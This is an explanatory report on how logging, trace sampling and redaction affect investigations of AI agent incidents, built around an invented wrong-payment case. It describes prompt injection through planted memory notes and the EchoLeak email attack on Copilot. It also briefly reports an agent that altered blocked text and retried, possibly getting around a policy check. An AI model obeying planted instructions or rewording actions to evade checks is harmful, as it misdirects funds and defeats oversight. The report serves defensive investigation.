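# Logging, trace sampling and redaction in the investigation of AI incidents

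## What investigators need from the records of an AI system

An AI agent carries out tasks by acting on other software, for example to search a database, send an email or pay a bill, with little human supervision. Most current agents combine a language model, which takes in and produces text, with ordinary code called the scaffold, which passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. When an agent causes harm, the operator's own engineers, an outside security firm or a regulator may have to work out why. Asking the agent afterwards settles little, because a language model keeps nothing from an earlier run except the text that the scaffold gives it again, and any account it offers is newly generated. Investigators therefore work from stored records of what went into the system, what came out, and what its tools did.

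In an invented example, a company runs a purchasing assistant, an AI agent with access to the company's email, its bank's payment interface and a memory (notes that persist from one run to the next). A clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice from a paper supplier, and the money goes into the wrong account.

### One payment, step by step

The run starts when the scaffold assembles the context, before the model produces anything. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) included when sampling from the model. The purchasing assistant's context contains the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, the text of the invoice, any notes from memory about this supplier, and descriptions of the available tools. If an outsider has planted content in the inbox or the memory, the context may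 include that too.

The scaffold then calls the model by sending it the context. The model returns text, perhaps some reasoning (the chain of thought) and then a request to use the payment tool with a particular amount and account number. The scaffold makes the tool call by passing that request to the bank's interface, and the bank moves the money. The scaffold adds the tool's reply to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished or a limit stops it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also describes agent runs as a loop of execution between inputs and outputs.

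Each step can leave a record, and the vocabulary for these records comes from ordinary software engineering. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes shared formats for monitoring data, defines a log as a timestamped message from some component, which need not belong to any particular request. (More loosely, a log is any stored, time-ordered record of events in a system.) A span covers one unit of work and has a name, a start, an end and some attributes. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one request, nested under a root span that covers the whole request. The invoice run could leave a root span with smaller spans under it for the memory lookup, each model call and the payment. According to OpenTelemetry's *Glossary*, a log record may also include the identifiers of a trace and a span. An investigator can use these to attach the message to the right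 step, but if they are missing, somebody has to match timestamps by hand.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (April 2026 version) define spans for agent invocations, retrievals and tool executions. They require or recommend, to varying degrees, attributes such as the model's name, the conversation identifier, the sampling temperature and the number of input and output tokens. The message text and system instructions are "Opt-In", so the instrumentation leaves them out unless somebody switches them on. Under those defaults, the invoice run might leave a span that records 6,140 input tokens and 212 output tokens but none of the text.

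A transcript is the full text of a run, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the operator keeps it, the reasoning. A trace can contain a transcript if message content is switched on. Without that content, a trace mostly shows which steps ran and when. This helps investigators find a slow or failed step, but it is not much help when a payment went to the wrong place without an error.

The record of the outside effect is held separately, at the bank. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for activity logs, which they describe as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent. They wanted both the company that runs the agent and the tool's provider to keep these logs. The company sees how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the provider sees more of what the tool itself did. In the invoice case, the bank's ledger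 shows which account received the money and when, but not why the assistant asked for that account.

### Three explanations for one wrong payment

Suppose the invoice showed the correct account number, but the model swapped two digits when it wrote the payment request. This is a one-off model error, which is a rare wrong output from a sound context in a system whose safeguards were configured as intended.

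Or suppose the trouble began nine days earlier, when the assistant saved a document to its memory. The document contained an instruction, planted by a fraudster, to send all future payments for the paper supplier to a new account. On the day of the invoice, the scaffold loaded the document into the context and the model followed the instruction. This is poisoned context, in which planted or corrupted material misdirects the model, even though the model itself may be working much as usual.

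Or suppose that two days before the payment, somebody changed a configuration setting and payments stopped going to a person for approval. The explanation is then a failure of organisational control, meaning a failure by people or procedures. Other examples are a change that nobody reviewed and an alert that nobody acted on.

The missing approval explains why the payment went out, but not why the number was wrong. Either a model error or the planted instruction caused the wrong number. If the company had had a working approval step, a clerk might have rejected the odd request that the planted instruction produced. The fraudster's note and the lack of checking can therefore both be causes of the loss. An investigator who stops after finding the note will clean out the memory but leave the payments unchecked.

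The definition of a one-off model error is deliberately strict. If a model swaps two digits in a payment, and the payment goes through only because the approval step was no longer in place, the case is a control failure in which the model supplied the wrong number. It counts as a one-off model error only if a person looked at the payment and missed the swapped digits, or if the company had decided in advance that payments of this kind need no review.

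*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of agent failures in general. It describes the consequence as the product of the model's behaviour combined with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. An investigation therefore has to recover the causal path, the sequence of inputs, decisions and missing safeguards that led to the failure, rather than pick a single cause from a list.

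### The 2025 framework for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the most developed attempt to identify which records investigators need. Its framework draws on accident investigation, where analysts treat a crash as the end of a chain of causes running from the organisation down to the pilot's last mistake. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

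System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment or task, such as a vague request, a tool with too many privileges or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent responds to these factors. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and note that the labels describe visible behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors.

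In the invoice example, swapping two digits would be a failure of action execution. Obeying the planted note would be a failure of understanding or decision-making. An insecure source of information (contextual) and a scaffold that failed to filter out the note (system) would have contributed to it.

To test such hypotheses Ezell and colleagues call for three classes of information:

- Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of every component, so they include the transcript but also the traffic through filters, parsers and other parts of the scaffold.
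- System documentation and access covers model versions, settings, change logs and, in serious cases, access to the system itself so that investigators can rerun the incident.
- Tool information covers which tools the agent had, in which version, with what permissions, and what state each tool was in before and after the agent used it.

They then match records to causes. User prompts, outside content and tool information bear on contextual factors, while scaffold logs and change logs bear on system factors. No record is specific to cognitive errors, so an investigator has to infer them from the model's reasoning text, its responses and the log metadata, all of which also bear on the other kinds of factor. Ezell and colleagues warn that the reasoning text, the most tempting of these to rely on, does not always reflect the process that produced the output. A chain of thought that mentions the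 planted note is good evidence that the note played a part, but one that omits it is weak evidence that the note didn't.

Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user clicking anything. From public information, they could identify a factor of each kind: the scaffold neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output, an attacker had placed text in an inbox the assistant could read, and the model followed the instructions. They could not determine why it did so. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures need different fixes, but the intermediate prompts, reasoning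 text and change logs for the defences, which might have helped investigators tell which one occurred, were not public.

The framework has no real counterpart to organisational influences and unsafe supervision, the upper two of the four levels in the aviation scheme that inspired it. Its list of factors runs from data poisoning to badly structured tool requests, but has no entry for an approval step that somebody removed or an alert that nobody read. An investigator could, at a stretch, file the removed approval step under scaffolding, but would have nowhere to record who allowed the change. The table below therefore matches records to causes as the framework does, but also covers the company around the agent.

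| Explanation | What the investigator has to establish | Records for the invoice case | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off model error | The context held the right number and nothing misleading, the payment request held a wrong number, and the safeguards stood as intended | Full transcript of the payment run; exact arguments of the payment call; model version and settings; configuration history | The operator, sometimes the model's developer |
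| Poisoned context | The wrong number came from planted material, and that material reached the model by a known route | The same transcript, including the notes from memory; the record of the memory entry nine days earlier; the original document | The operator; whoever runs the email or document system |
| Failure of organisational control | A safeguard that should have stopped the payment was absent or ignored, and somebody's decision or neglect made it so | The written approval rule; the history of configuration changes; approval records; alerts and the staff's response to them | The operator's engineering, finance and security staff |

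The one-off model error is the hardest of the three to establish, even though it is the easiest to assume. An investigator has to show that nothing in the context was misleading, which is impossible with a partial transcript because the missing part might contain a planted line.

Poisoned context poses a different difficulty because it may be older than the request under investigation. A trace covers one request, and the assistant saved the document nine days earlier, in another run. Chan and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem in 2024, noting that logs may have to outlast the agent that produced them and that investigators may have to join the logs of several agents when one effectively continues another.

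Investigators have to interpret even a complete record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports the outcome. According to the survey, a false memory item can cause an action without supporting anything. The planted note fits this description because it caused the payment but gave no good reason for it.

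Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* that investigators reconstructing an incident must recover the right value and also identify the preserved record that supports it. They built 64 checkable cases from saved runs of a simulated banking agent and had two language models reconstruct where information had come from. Both gave better-supported reconstructions when the evidence explicitly linked citation identifiers to their records. Renaming the identifiers gave no consistent benefit. Sixty-four cases from one simulated bank is a small sample, but the argument for identifying the supporting record depends little on the statistics. If the wrong account number appears both in a forged invoice and in a note in the agent's memory, the number in the payment request does not show which one the model used.

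### Evidence that lies outside the trace

Most of the records for a control failure are outside the trace, which follows only one request through the software. Somebody made the configuration change in a different system two days before the request, and any discussion about whether to make it took place in email or a ticket queue.

Approvals happen during a run, so traces could record them. But Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that approvals, retries, fallbacks and handoffs between agents are often missing from agent records or only weakly represented. In their example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but not the steps between them. The agent tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent altered the text and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of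 these steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

Nian and colleagues also prove a small result about missing fields in records. Checking a record against a machine-checkable rule, such as "this tool requires prior approval from a user", has three possible outcomes: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If a field that the rule depends on is missing from every relevant step, the record is always insufficient, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep theorem, but it has a severe consequence for log design. An operator can store every model call for a year and still be unable to show whether anyone approved a single payment, because the log format has no field for approvals.

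A missing record is ambiguous as well. If the invoice trace contains no approval span, nobody may have approved the payment, or approvals at this company may happen in the finance department's own software, which sends nothing to the tracing system. Nian and colleagues treat distinguishing a phase that did not occur from one that nobody recorded as an open measurement problem, and suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase. The configuration history would resolve the invoice case, because a dated entry showing the approval setting changed from on to off is better evidence than any number of traces without approvals.

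Software can add more of this evidence to the record of a run. Nian and colleagues describe a gate called Aegis that intercepts each tool call before it executes, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with a model call that takes seconds, so delay is a poor reason for having no approval records. But a gate only writes records while it is running. In the invoice case, somebody had switched off human approval, and the evidence of that has to come from whatever system records changes to that setting.

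Public reports of agent failures also contain little information about how safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems, including 92 safety failures with no attacker involved, 87 of which caused actual harm. Their scheme has fields for the safeguards in each case and whether something bypassed them, but they left the outcomes of those safeguards out of their quantitative analysis because the sources gave too little detail. The collection therefore can't show how often a missing safeguard let a model's mistake cause a loss. Even with that information, it could not give a failure rate, because it contains only events that people chose to publish.

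### Why operators do not keep everything

Ezell and colleagues come close to recommending that operators store everything. They want developers and deployers to keep complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and longer if they are needed for an investigation. Operators have several reasons to keep less.

Complete records can be very large because agents call the model repeatedly, and each call typically carries the whole context so far. If a run makes 30 model calls while its context grows steadily from 4,000 tokens to 62,000, the inputs add up to about 990,000 tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes of text at four characters per token. At 100,000 runs a day, that comes to 400 gigabytes daily. An operator who stores only the new text at each step needs about a sixteenth of that, but an investigator then has to rebuild each context, and the result may not match what the model received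 if the scaffold trimmed or summarised anything along the way.

A large company could probably afford the disk space for detailed logs. Making the logs searchable and having people who can interpret them costs more. Chan and colleagues point out that more detailed logs take more resources and expertise to analyse, and they allow for logs that hold only summaries, samples or sufficiently significant actions.

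Privacy is an even stronger reason to limit logging. If an agent has access to someone's email and files, its logs will be full of their contents, and data protection law may treat those logs as personal data. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over enough of what people do, information about the agents becomes information about their users, which governments or companies could abuse for surveillance. Business customers also worry about their own secrets and ask for services that log nothing. Ezell and colleagues note that organisations are reluctant to document incidents in detail because they are unsure what liability this creates.

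A complete archive of transcripts helps investigators, but it also creates a security risk. Activity logs can contain passwords and access keys that a user or developer gave the agent, along with confidential material the agent retrieved, and anyone who breaks into the archive could obtain them.

Most operators use some mixture of sampling, which keeps some traces and drops the rest, and redaction, which removes or masks sensitive content in the traces they keep. Sampling could discard the run in which the purchasing assistant saved the planted document, an uneventful run with no errors. A redaction filter would very likely mask bank account numbers.

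## How sampling decides which traces survive

A sampler is the part of a tracing system that selects which traces to store. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* defines a "sampled" trace as one the system kept, so it is incorrect to describe discarded data as "sampled out". It justifies sampling on the grounds that when most requests succeed and look alike, 1% of them can represent the other 99% very accurately. A 1% sample is enough for an engineer measuring how slow a service was last Tuesday, but it will usually not contain the trace needed to investigate one wrong payment.

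Much of current practice goes back to Google. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a tracer built into nearly every program the company ran in production. Its first production version kept, on average, one trace in 1,024. Google sampled partly to limit the effect on speed. Tracing every request on a web search cluster raised average latency by 16.3%, while tracing one in 16 raised it by 2.1%, which was within the experimental error. Sampling also limited storage, and even the sampled traces came to more than a terabyte a day.

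Sigelman and colleagues argued that such thin sampling did little harm, because any notable pattern in a busy service would recur thousands of times. That is likely to hold for a slow database or a faulty network link, but a fraudster's note in one company's memory store may cause only a single payment, and sampling would probably miss its trace.

### Head sampling

Head sampling means deciding at the start of a trace whether to keep it. When a request arrives, the tracing library gives it a trace identifier, which is a long random number, and keeps the trace with a fixed probability *p*. The decision travels with the request. According to OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies*, each later service keeps its spans if the parent was kept, drops them if the parent was dropped, and makes a new random choice only if there is no parent.

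This uses few computing resources because the software never creates the spans of an unsampled trace, as Honeycomb points out. Investigators therefore cannot recover those spans later.

A head sampler is also limited to the attributes that exist when the span starts, according to the documentation for OpenTelemetry's Erlang and Elixir library. In the invoice example, those might include the clerk's name and the type of request, but not the payment, which comes several steps later. The library keeps every trace by default, so its head sampler drops traces only if an operator has configured it to. Jaeger, an open-source tracer, keeps 0.1% of traces by default, according to *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which also reports that some production systems keep as little as 0.001%.

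If the same failure happens *k* times and the sampler keeps each trace independently with probability *p*, it drops all *k* traces with probability (1 − *p*)^*k* and keeps at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Share of traces kept | 1 failure | 20 failures | 300 failures | 3,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

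The right-hand column describes Dapper's situation, where an event repeats thousands of times and even a low sampling rate captures some of the repeats. Most serious agent incidents belong in the left-hand column because they involve far fewer repeats. If an agent misdirects 20 payments and the system samples 1% of traces, there is an 82% chance that the store contains none of them.

### Consistent sampling by trace identifier

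The arithmetic above assumes that the system keeps or drops each trace as a whole. If a request passes through four services and each independently samples at 10%, all four keep their spans with probability 0.1^4, or once in 10,000 requests. About 34% of requests still leave at least one span, so the store holds more than 3,000 partial traces for every complete one.

Services can all make the same sampling decision about a trace by deriving it from the trace identifier, which every service already has. Dapper did this in a second round of sampling, when it collected the data. The collector hashed the identifier to a number between 0 and 1 and kept the span only if the number was below a set value. Because all spans of a trace share an identifier, the collector kept or discarded them together.

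OpenTelemetry's newer rule works in much the same way:

1. Take the last 56 bits of the trace identifier as a random number *R*.
2. For a service that should keep a fraction *p* of traces, set a threshold *T* = (1 − *p*) × 2^56.
3. Keep the span if *R* is at least *T*.

A service set to 10% keeps the traces whose numbers fall in the top tenth of the range. A service set to 1% keeps those in the top hundredth, all of which the first service also keeps. Four services set to 10% now keep the same traces, so they record the whole path of one request in 10. OpenTelemetry took years to adopt this method because its members had trouble agreeing on which bits of the identifier were reliably random. Until then, its specification carried a warning that the percentage sampler was safe only at the root of a trace.

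Consistent sampling still leaves most traces incomplete if one service keeps far less than the others. In OpenTelemetry's example, a front end keeps every span, a storage service keeps one in 10 and a cache keeps one in 1,000, so only one trace in 1,000 is complete. In an agent, the service that keeps the least might be a busy retrieval service, in which case most stored runs would lack the step that brought in outside documents.

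### Caps on the rate

When a system keeps a fixed percentage of traces, stored data grows with traffic, so many operators cap the number of traces kept per second instead. Sigelman and colleagues were already moving Dapper to a target number of traces per unit of time, so that quiet services would keep a larger share of their traces than busy ones. With a cap of 100 traces a second, a system keeps 10% of its traces at 1,000 requests a second and 1% at 10,000.

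Suppose that a software vendor hosts the purchasing assistant for thousands of companies under such a cap. The assistant saved the planted document on a quiet Sunday, at 1,000 requests a second, and made the payment nine days later in the month-end rush, at 10,000. The two traces have different identifiers, so the sampler treats them independently:

- Both traces survive in 1 case out of 1,000.
- Only the memory write survives in 99 cases. The investigator can see the assistant saving a strange document, but not what it did with it.
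- Only the payment survives in 9 cases. If the trace includes message content, the investigator can see the planted note in the context, but not how it got into memory.
- Neither survives in the other 891.

Consistent sampling as usually set up does not help here, because it keeps the parts of a single trace together and the invoice case requires two traces. OpenTelemetry offers a partial solution, since its rule lets software supply the random number and use the same one for several traces. If the scaffold stored that number with each memory entry and reused it whenever it loaded the entry, both traces would survive in 1 case out of 100, since any number in the top hundredth is also in the top tenth. Somebody would have to build this into the agent's memory. The method also fails when a run loads notes from five earlier runs, because the new trace can carry only one of their five numbers.

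### Tail sampling

Tail sampling postpones the decision whether to keep a trace until most or all of its spans have arrived. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) describes the standard open-source version. The processor runs in a separate program called a collector, where it holds incoming spans in memory and groups them by trace identifier. It waits 30 seconds by default and then checks each trace against the operator's rules. It keeps a trace that matches any rule, unless the trace also matches a "drop" rule.

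*Tail Sampling*, a guide from the monitoring vendor SigNoz, gives a typical set of rules, which keep every trace with an error, every trace that took longer than a second, and 5% of the rest. These rules are sensible for an ordinary website but suit agents badly, because a run with several model calls nearly always takes longer than a second. The operator therefore has to raise the limit until only extreme runs exceed it.

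The error rule has a worse problem, because it only catches technical errors, such as a crashed tool or a request that timed out. In the invoice case, the bank accepted the payment and the tool reported success, and the run that saved the document had no errors either. If the latency limit were raised so that it caught neither run, each run would have only a 5% chance of being kept, and both would survive in one case in 400. An agent that deletes the wrong file or emails the wrong customer also triggers no error, because the request succeeds.

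*Agent Trace Sampling*, a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends an additional rule that keeps the runs that use the most tokens. This should catch an agent stuck in a loop, but the invoice run used an unremarkable 6,140 input tokens.

A better approach is to write rules about what the agent did. OpenTelemetry's processor can match on the attributes of any span, so an operator can keep every trace that contains a payment or a write to memory. Such a rule would have kept both invoice runs. However, somebody has to list the dangerous actions before the incident. Payments are an obvious candidate, but an operator might leave out memory writes because saving a document looks harmless, even though someone could have planted something in it.

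Long runs cause another problem. Tracing libraries normally send a span when its step ends, so a collector that decides after 30 seconds has only the early steps of a four-minute agent run. If it drops the trace, an error in the third minute does not reverse the decision. The processor applies the same decision to late spans for as long as it keeps that decision in memory. After that, by default, it treats them as a new trace and decides again, which can leave the end of a run without its beginning. Operators can lengthen the wait or switch on a cache of past decisions, and the tianpan.co post describes waits of 30 to 90 seconds as normal for agents. But a longer wait needs more memory, and no practical setting covers a run that lasts several hours.

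### Retroactive sampling

Zhang and colleagues wanted the selectivity of tail sampling without the cost of sending every trace to a collector. Their system, Hindsight, exploits the fact that writing a span to a machine's own memory is very cheap, while transmitting, processing and storing it is not. It works as follows:

1. Every machine records every request in local memory and sends nothing.
2. Each request carries a "breadcrumb", the address of the machine it came from, and the next machine stores it.
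3. When the software on any machine detects a symptom, such as an exception or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger with the trace identifier.
4. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine, and each one sends its part of the trace to permanent storage.
5. Each machine overwrites its oldest data when memory runs low.

Zhang and colleagues tested Hindsight on a benchmark of 93 services modelled on traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, and marked 1% of requests as the rare cases worth keeping. Head sampling at 1% captured about 1% of those cases. Hindsight captured 99% to 100% of them at every load, up to about 14,000 requests a second, and reduced peak throughput by less than 3.5%.

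Hindsight can save a trace only if the trigger fires before the machines overwrite the data. The researchers call the time before data is overwritten the event horizon, and estimate it at about a minute with the default gigabyte of memory. With a tenth of that memory, more than 90% of triggered traces survived when the trigger was delayed by three seconds, but fewer than 20% survived a delay of 6.4 seconds.

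A trigger can also request related traces, for example the 10 requests that were in a queue before the slow one. Tail samplers have no good way to do this, because they evaluate each trace separately and may send related traces to different collectors. In the invoice case, the explanation is also in an earlier trace, but that trace is nine days old, which is about 13,000 times the event horizon. The trigger wouldn't fire either, because no machine showed a symptom at the time of the payment. The first sign of trouble may be an angry email from the paper supplier three weeks later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim success only for problems with symptoms that software can detect soon after the cause.

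### Losses that nobody chose

Tracing systems discard some traces under rules the operator chose, but they also lose data by accident, mostly under heavy load.

Losses can begin inside the application. In OpenTelemetry's library for the Go language, finished spans wait in a queue with a default capacity of 2,048. If the queue fills, the library drops spans unless the operator has configured it to make the application wait. If the collector briefly stops responding, ten agent runs of 200 spans each nearly fill the queue.

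By default, the OpenTelemetry Collector's tail sampler holds up to 50,000 traces in memory. Once that limit is reached, each new trace pushes out the oldest. If the sampler waits 30 seconds before deciding whether to keep a trace, it can handle about 1,667 new traces a second. At a steady 5,000 a second, a trace stays in memory for only 10 seconds, so the sampler discards it before applying any rule, including the rule to keep every error. SigNoz notes that when a collector shuts down, it decides which of the waiting traces to keep using only the spans that have arrived.

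Zhang and colleagues measured how tail sampling degrades as load rises. In their benchmark, it captured nearly all of the marked traces at 1,000 requests a second. At 2,000 it captured 71% of them whole, and at 3,000 it captured 28%. At peak load it yielded fewer whole traces of the marked requests than 1% head sampling, because the queues were dropping spans indiscriminately. Agent platforms will probably show the same pattern, but not necessarily at the same thresholds. They will rarely handle thousands of runs a second, but a platform where each run produces hundreds of spans might fail at a much lower rate.

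Dropping spans at random affects long runs most. If the system loses 1% of spans at random, a five-span trace survives intact 95% of the time, while a 200-span trace does so only 13% of the time. The intact traces therefore come disproportionately from short, simple runs. Hindsight partly avoids this by ranking traces by a hash of their identifiers, so that all machines drop the same traces when they run out of room.

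An investigator can't treat the traces that survive a surge as a random sample. The incident itself may have caused the surge. An agent stuck in a loop, a wave of retries after an outage or an attacker sending thousands of requests will fill the queues, and the system will lose traces from the period under investigation.

Size limits also bias the sample against large traces. OpenTelemetry's tail sampler can cap the number of bytes per second, with an allowance for bursts that defaults to twice the cap. This rule never keeps a trace larger than the allowance, even when there is no other traffic. With a cap of one megabyte a second, the default allowance is two megabytes. The 30-call run described earlier carries about four megabytes of input text, so this rule will always reject its trace if the trace includes every context in full.

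A trace can survive sampling and still lose some or all of its text. New Relic, a monitoring company, truncates text values longer than 4,095 characters. Sematext drops values longer than 4,096 characters, according to its *Trace Data Limits*, but shows users how much it dropped. The 6,140 tokens of the invoice run come to roughly 24,600 characters. If the instrumentation stored them in one field, New Relic would keep the first sixth, which might contain only the company's standing instructions. The planted note would then be lost, and the case could be mistaken for a one-off model error. An investigator can detect the truncation by comparing the length of the text with the token count, because 4,095 characters make about 1,000 tokens, not 6,140.

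Tracing systems keep some record of the data they lose. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* requires libraries to make available the number of attributes, events and links they dropped because of limits. The tail sampler also counts the traces it discarded too early and those that were too large, and it measures how late spans arrived. These figures can show that the collector was losing traces on the afternoon of the payment, though not which ones, and that is reason enough not to read much into a gap.

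### Estimating rates from the traces that remain

Unlike accidental loss, random sampling can be corrected for when estimating totals. If the system kept a trace with probability *p*, that trace represents about 1/*p* requests. Dapper recorded the sampling probability with each trace for this purpose, and OpenTelemetry's newer rule records the sampling threshold.

The vendor with the cap of 100 traces a second stores 360,000 traces from a quiet hour and 360,000 from a busy one. If reviewers find 10 misdirected payments in the quiet-hour traces and 40 in the busy-hour traces, a simple count gives 50 failures in 720,000 traces, or one in 14,400. But each quiet-hour trace represents 10 requests and each busy-hour trace represents 100, so the weighted estimate is 4,100 failures in 39.6 million requests, or about one in 9,700. The simple count understates the failure rate because it gives too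 little weight to the busy hour, when most of the failures happened.

Weights matter even more when the rules favour errors. If a store holds 500 traces kept by an error rule and 500 kept by a 5% random rule, the random traces represent 10,000 requests. The error rate is therefore just under 5%, although an unweighted count would give 50%. To apply the weights, the analyst needs to know which rule kept each trace, and OpenTelemetry's processor records that only if the operator switches on an optional feature. If a rule excluded some class of traces altogether, weighting cannot recover it, because the store contains no traces of that class.

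Weighting also cannot recover the steps that led to a failure if its trace was not stored. In the busy hour above, 40 stored failures represent about 4,000 real ones. The other 3,960 or so probably happened, but investigators have no record of their context, their tool calls or the route by which a planted document could have arrived. A company can therefore have an excellent estimate of how often its agent misdirects payments and still be unable to explain a particular misdirected payment whose trace was not stored.

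A system can have many failures even when a sample of its traces shows none. Suppose investigators review 300 randomly kept traces and every payment is correct. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the sample is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which is up to about 1,000 wrong payments a day for an assistant that makes 100,000. The calculation works only for a random sample, so 300 traces without failures from an overflowing collector would not set the same limit on the failure rate.

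### Whether to sample AI traffic at all

Sentry, which sells software monitoring, argues in *Sampling Strategies* against sampling agent traces. It says the model calls in an agent run cost orders of magnitude more than the trace, so economising on the trace makes no sense. It also points out that a 10% sample misses 90% of agent failures. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* also tells readers not to sample traces of model and agent calls.

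Sentry makes money from stored traces, so its claim is worth checking. The 30-call run uses about 990,000 input tokens, which cost $1.98 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Ingesting and storing its four megabytes of text costs less than a cent at an assumed $2 per gigabyte. These figures support Sentry's claim, since the model calls cost about 250 times as much as the trace, and would still cost about 25 times as much if discounts for repeated text cut their price by 90%.

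The tianpan.co post contains a counterexample, a team whose bill for traces reached $81,000 and exceeded its spending on the model. The post names no company and gives no source, so the story is weak evidence, but it is possible. Whether tracing costs more than the model depends on how the vendor charges, how many times the instrumentation stores the same text, and how cheap the model is.

The older reasons for sampling also apply less to agents. A 16% delay mattered to a web search, but recording spans adds almost nothing to the duration of an agent run, because model calls are slow. Agents usually handle less traffic too. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second and advises against it at tens of small traces a second or fewer. A company with 100,000 agent runs a day averages just over one a second. Its traces are large, but it can store repeated text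 once or send large traces to cheaper storage, which OpenTelemetry also suggests for data that would otherwise be dropped.

For an agent that can spend money or change its own memory, the cost argument against sampling is strong. But sending every trace doesn't guarantee a complete record, because the extra volume makes accidental losses from full queues and size limits more likely. It also doesn't remove sensitive text from the traces.

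Full capture is also easy to misconfigure. Sentry uses head sampling, so an operator has to identify AI requests at the root of the trace. When an agent runs inside a web request, that means listing the web addresses that lead to agent runs. Sentry's sample code keeps every trace that starts at a listed address and 20% of all others. If the purchasing assistant saves documents through an email handler that isn't listed, the payment trace is kept, but the trace of the memory write has only a 20% chance of being kept.

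Sentry recommends that operators who can't keep every trace still record a few facts about every model call. Its example includes the model's name, the token counts, the time taken and a status, which would be "success" for the invoice run.

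## What redaction removes and what it can preserve

An operator that keeps every trace may still be unable to explain the wrong payment if it has redacted the account numbers. Redaction methods vary a lot in how much they leave for an investigator. The table shows how six of them would store the account number 20481937 and which of four basic tasks each one still allows.

| Method | What the log holds | Read the text | Match equal values | Test a suspected value | Replay the run |
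|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content not recorded | Nothing | No | No | No | No |
| Field deleted | The other fields | Other fields only | No | No | No |
| Masked by type | [BANK_ACCOUNT] | Yes, except masked values | No | No | With placeholders only |
| Pseudonym | [ACCOUNT_1] | Yes, except masked values | Yes, within the pseudonym's scope | Only with the table linking pseudonyms to values | With placeholders only |
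| Keyed hash | 9c41e7d0 | Yes, except masked values | Yes, while the key stays the same | Yes, with the key | With placeholders only |
| Encrypted original | A reference to a locked file | Yes, with the key | Yes, with the key | Yes, with the key | Yes, if the same model is still available |

A replay with placeholders gives the model an input it didn't receive in the original run. The replay might still show whether the model follows a planted instruction, because the wording of the instruction survives, but it can't show whether the model swaps digits, because placeholders have replaced them.

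### Content left out by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make message text, tool arguments, tool results and the list of retrieved documents opt-in. The stated reasons for leaving out message text are that it is bulky and often sensitive, and that it may need stricter access rules than ordinary monitoring data. Even if an operator opts in to the document list, the recommended minimum for each document is an identifier and a relevance score, which leaves out its text and version number.

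OpenTelemetry now maintains these conventions in a separate repository, according to its notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, says content capture is still opt-in in the current conventions.

Products differ in whether they capture content by default. NVIDIA leaves content capture off by default in NeMo Guardrails, its library for filtering what goes into and out of a model. Microsoft's AI library for .NET does the same, according to its source file *TelemetryHelpers.cs*. The library from Axiom, a monitoring company, captures full prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the developer chooses another policy. Two companies could therefore have the same incident but different evidence because their developers chose different libraries and kept the default settings.

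Investigators also need to check which capture setting was in effect. In NVIDIA's library, an environment variable (a setting outside the program's own files) can turn capture on or off regardless of the configuration file, so a file with capture switched on doesn't prove that the library captured anything. The Python tools in OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util* can put content on spans, in separate events, in both or in neither. This means the text of a run may be missing from the trace but stored elsewhere.

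### Deleted fields and masked values

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured how much redaction hinders diagnosis and how well it hides identities. They scripted three data-processing workflows with invented customers, introduced faults into 210 of 240 runs, and exported each trace in several redacted versions. A diagnostic program read each version and could propose a configuration change. The researchers then reran the workflow and checked the output. A separate matching program tried to pick the right customer from a catalogue of 32 by searching the trace for identifiers, including encoded ones.

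| Version of the trace | Faulty runs with correct output after diagnosis (of 210) | Customer's identifier exposed (of 240) | Customer singled out (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Selected fields deleted | 140 | 226 | 221 |
| Masked by pattern | 140 | 163 | 225 |
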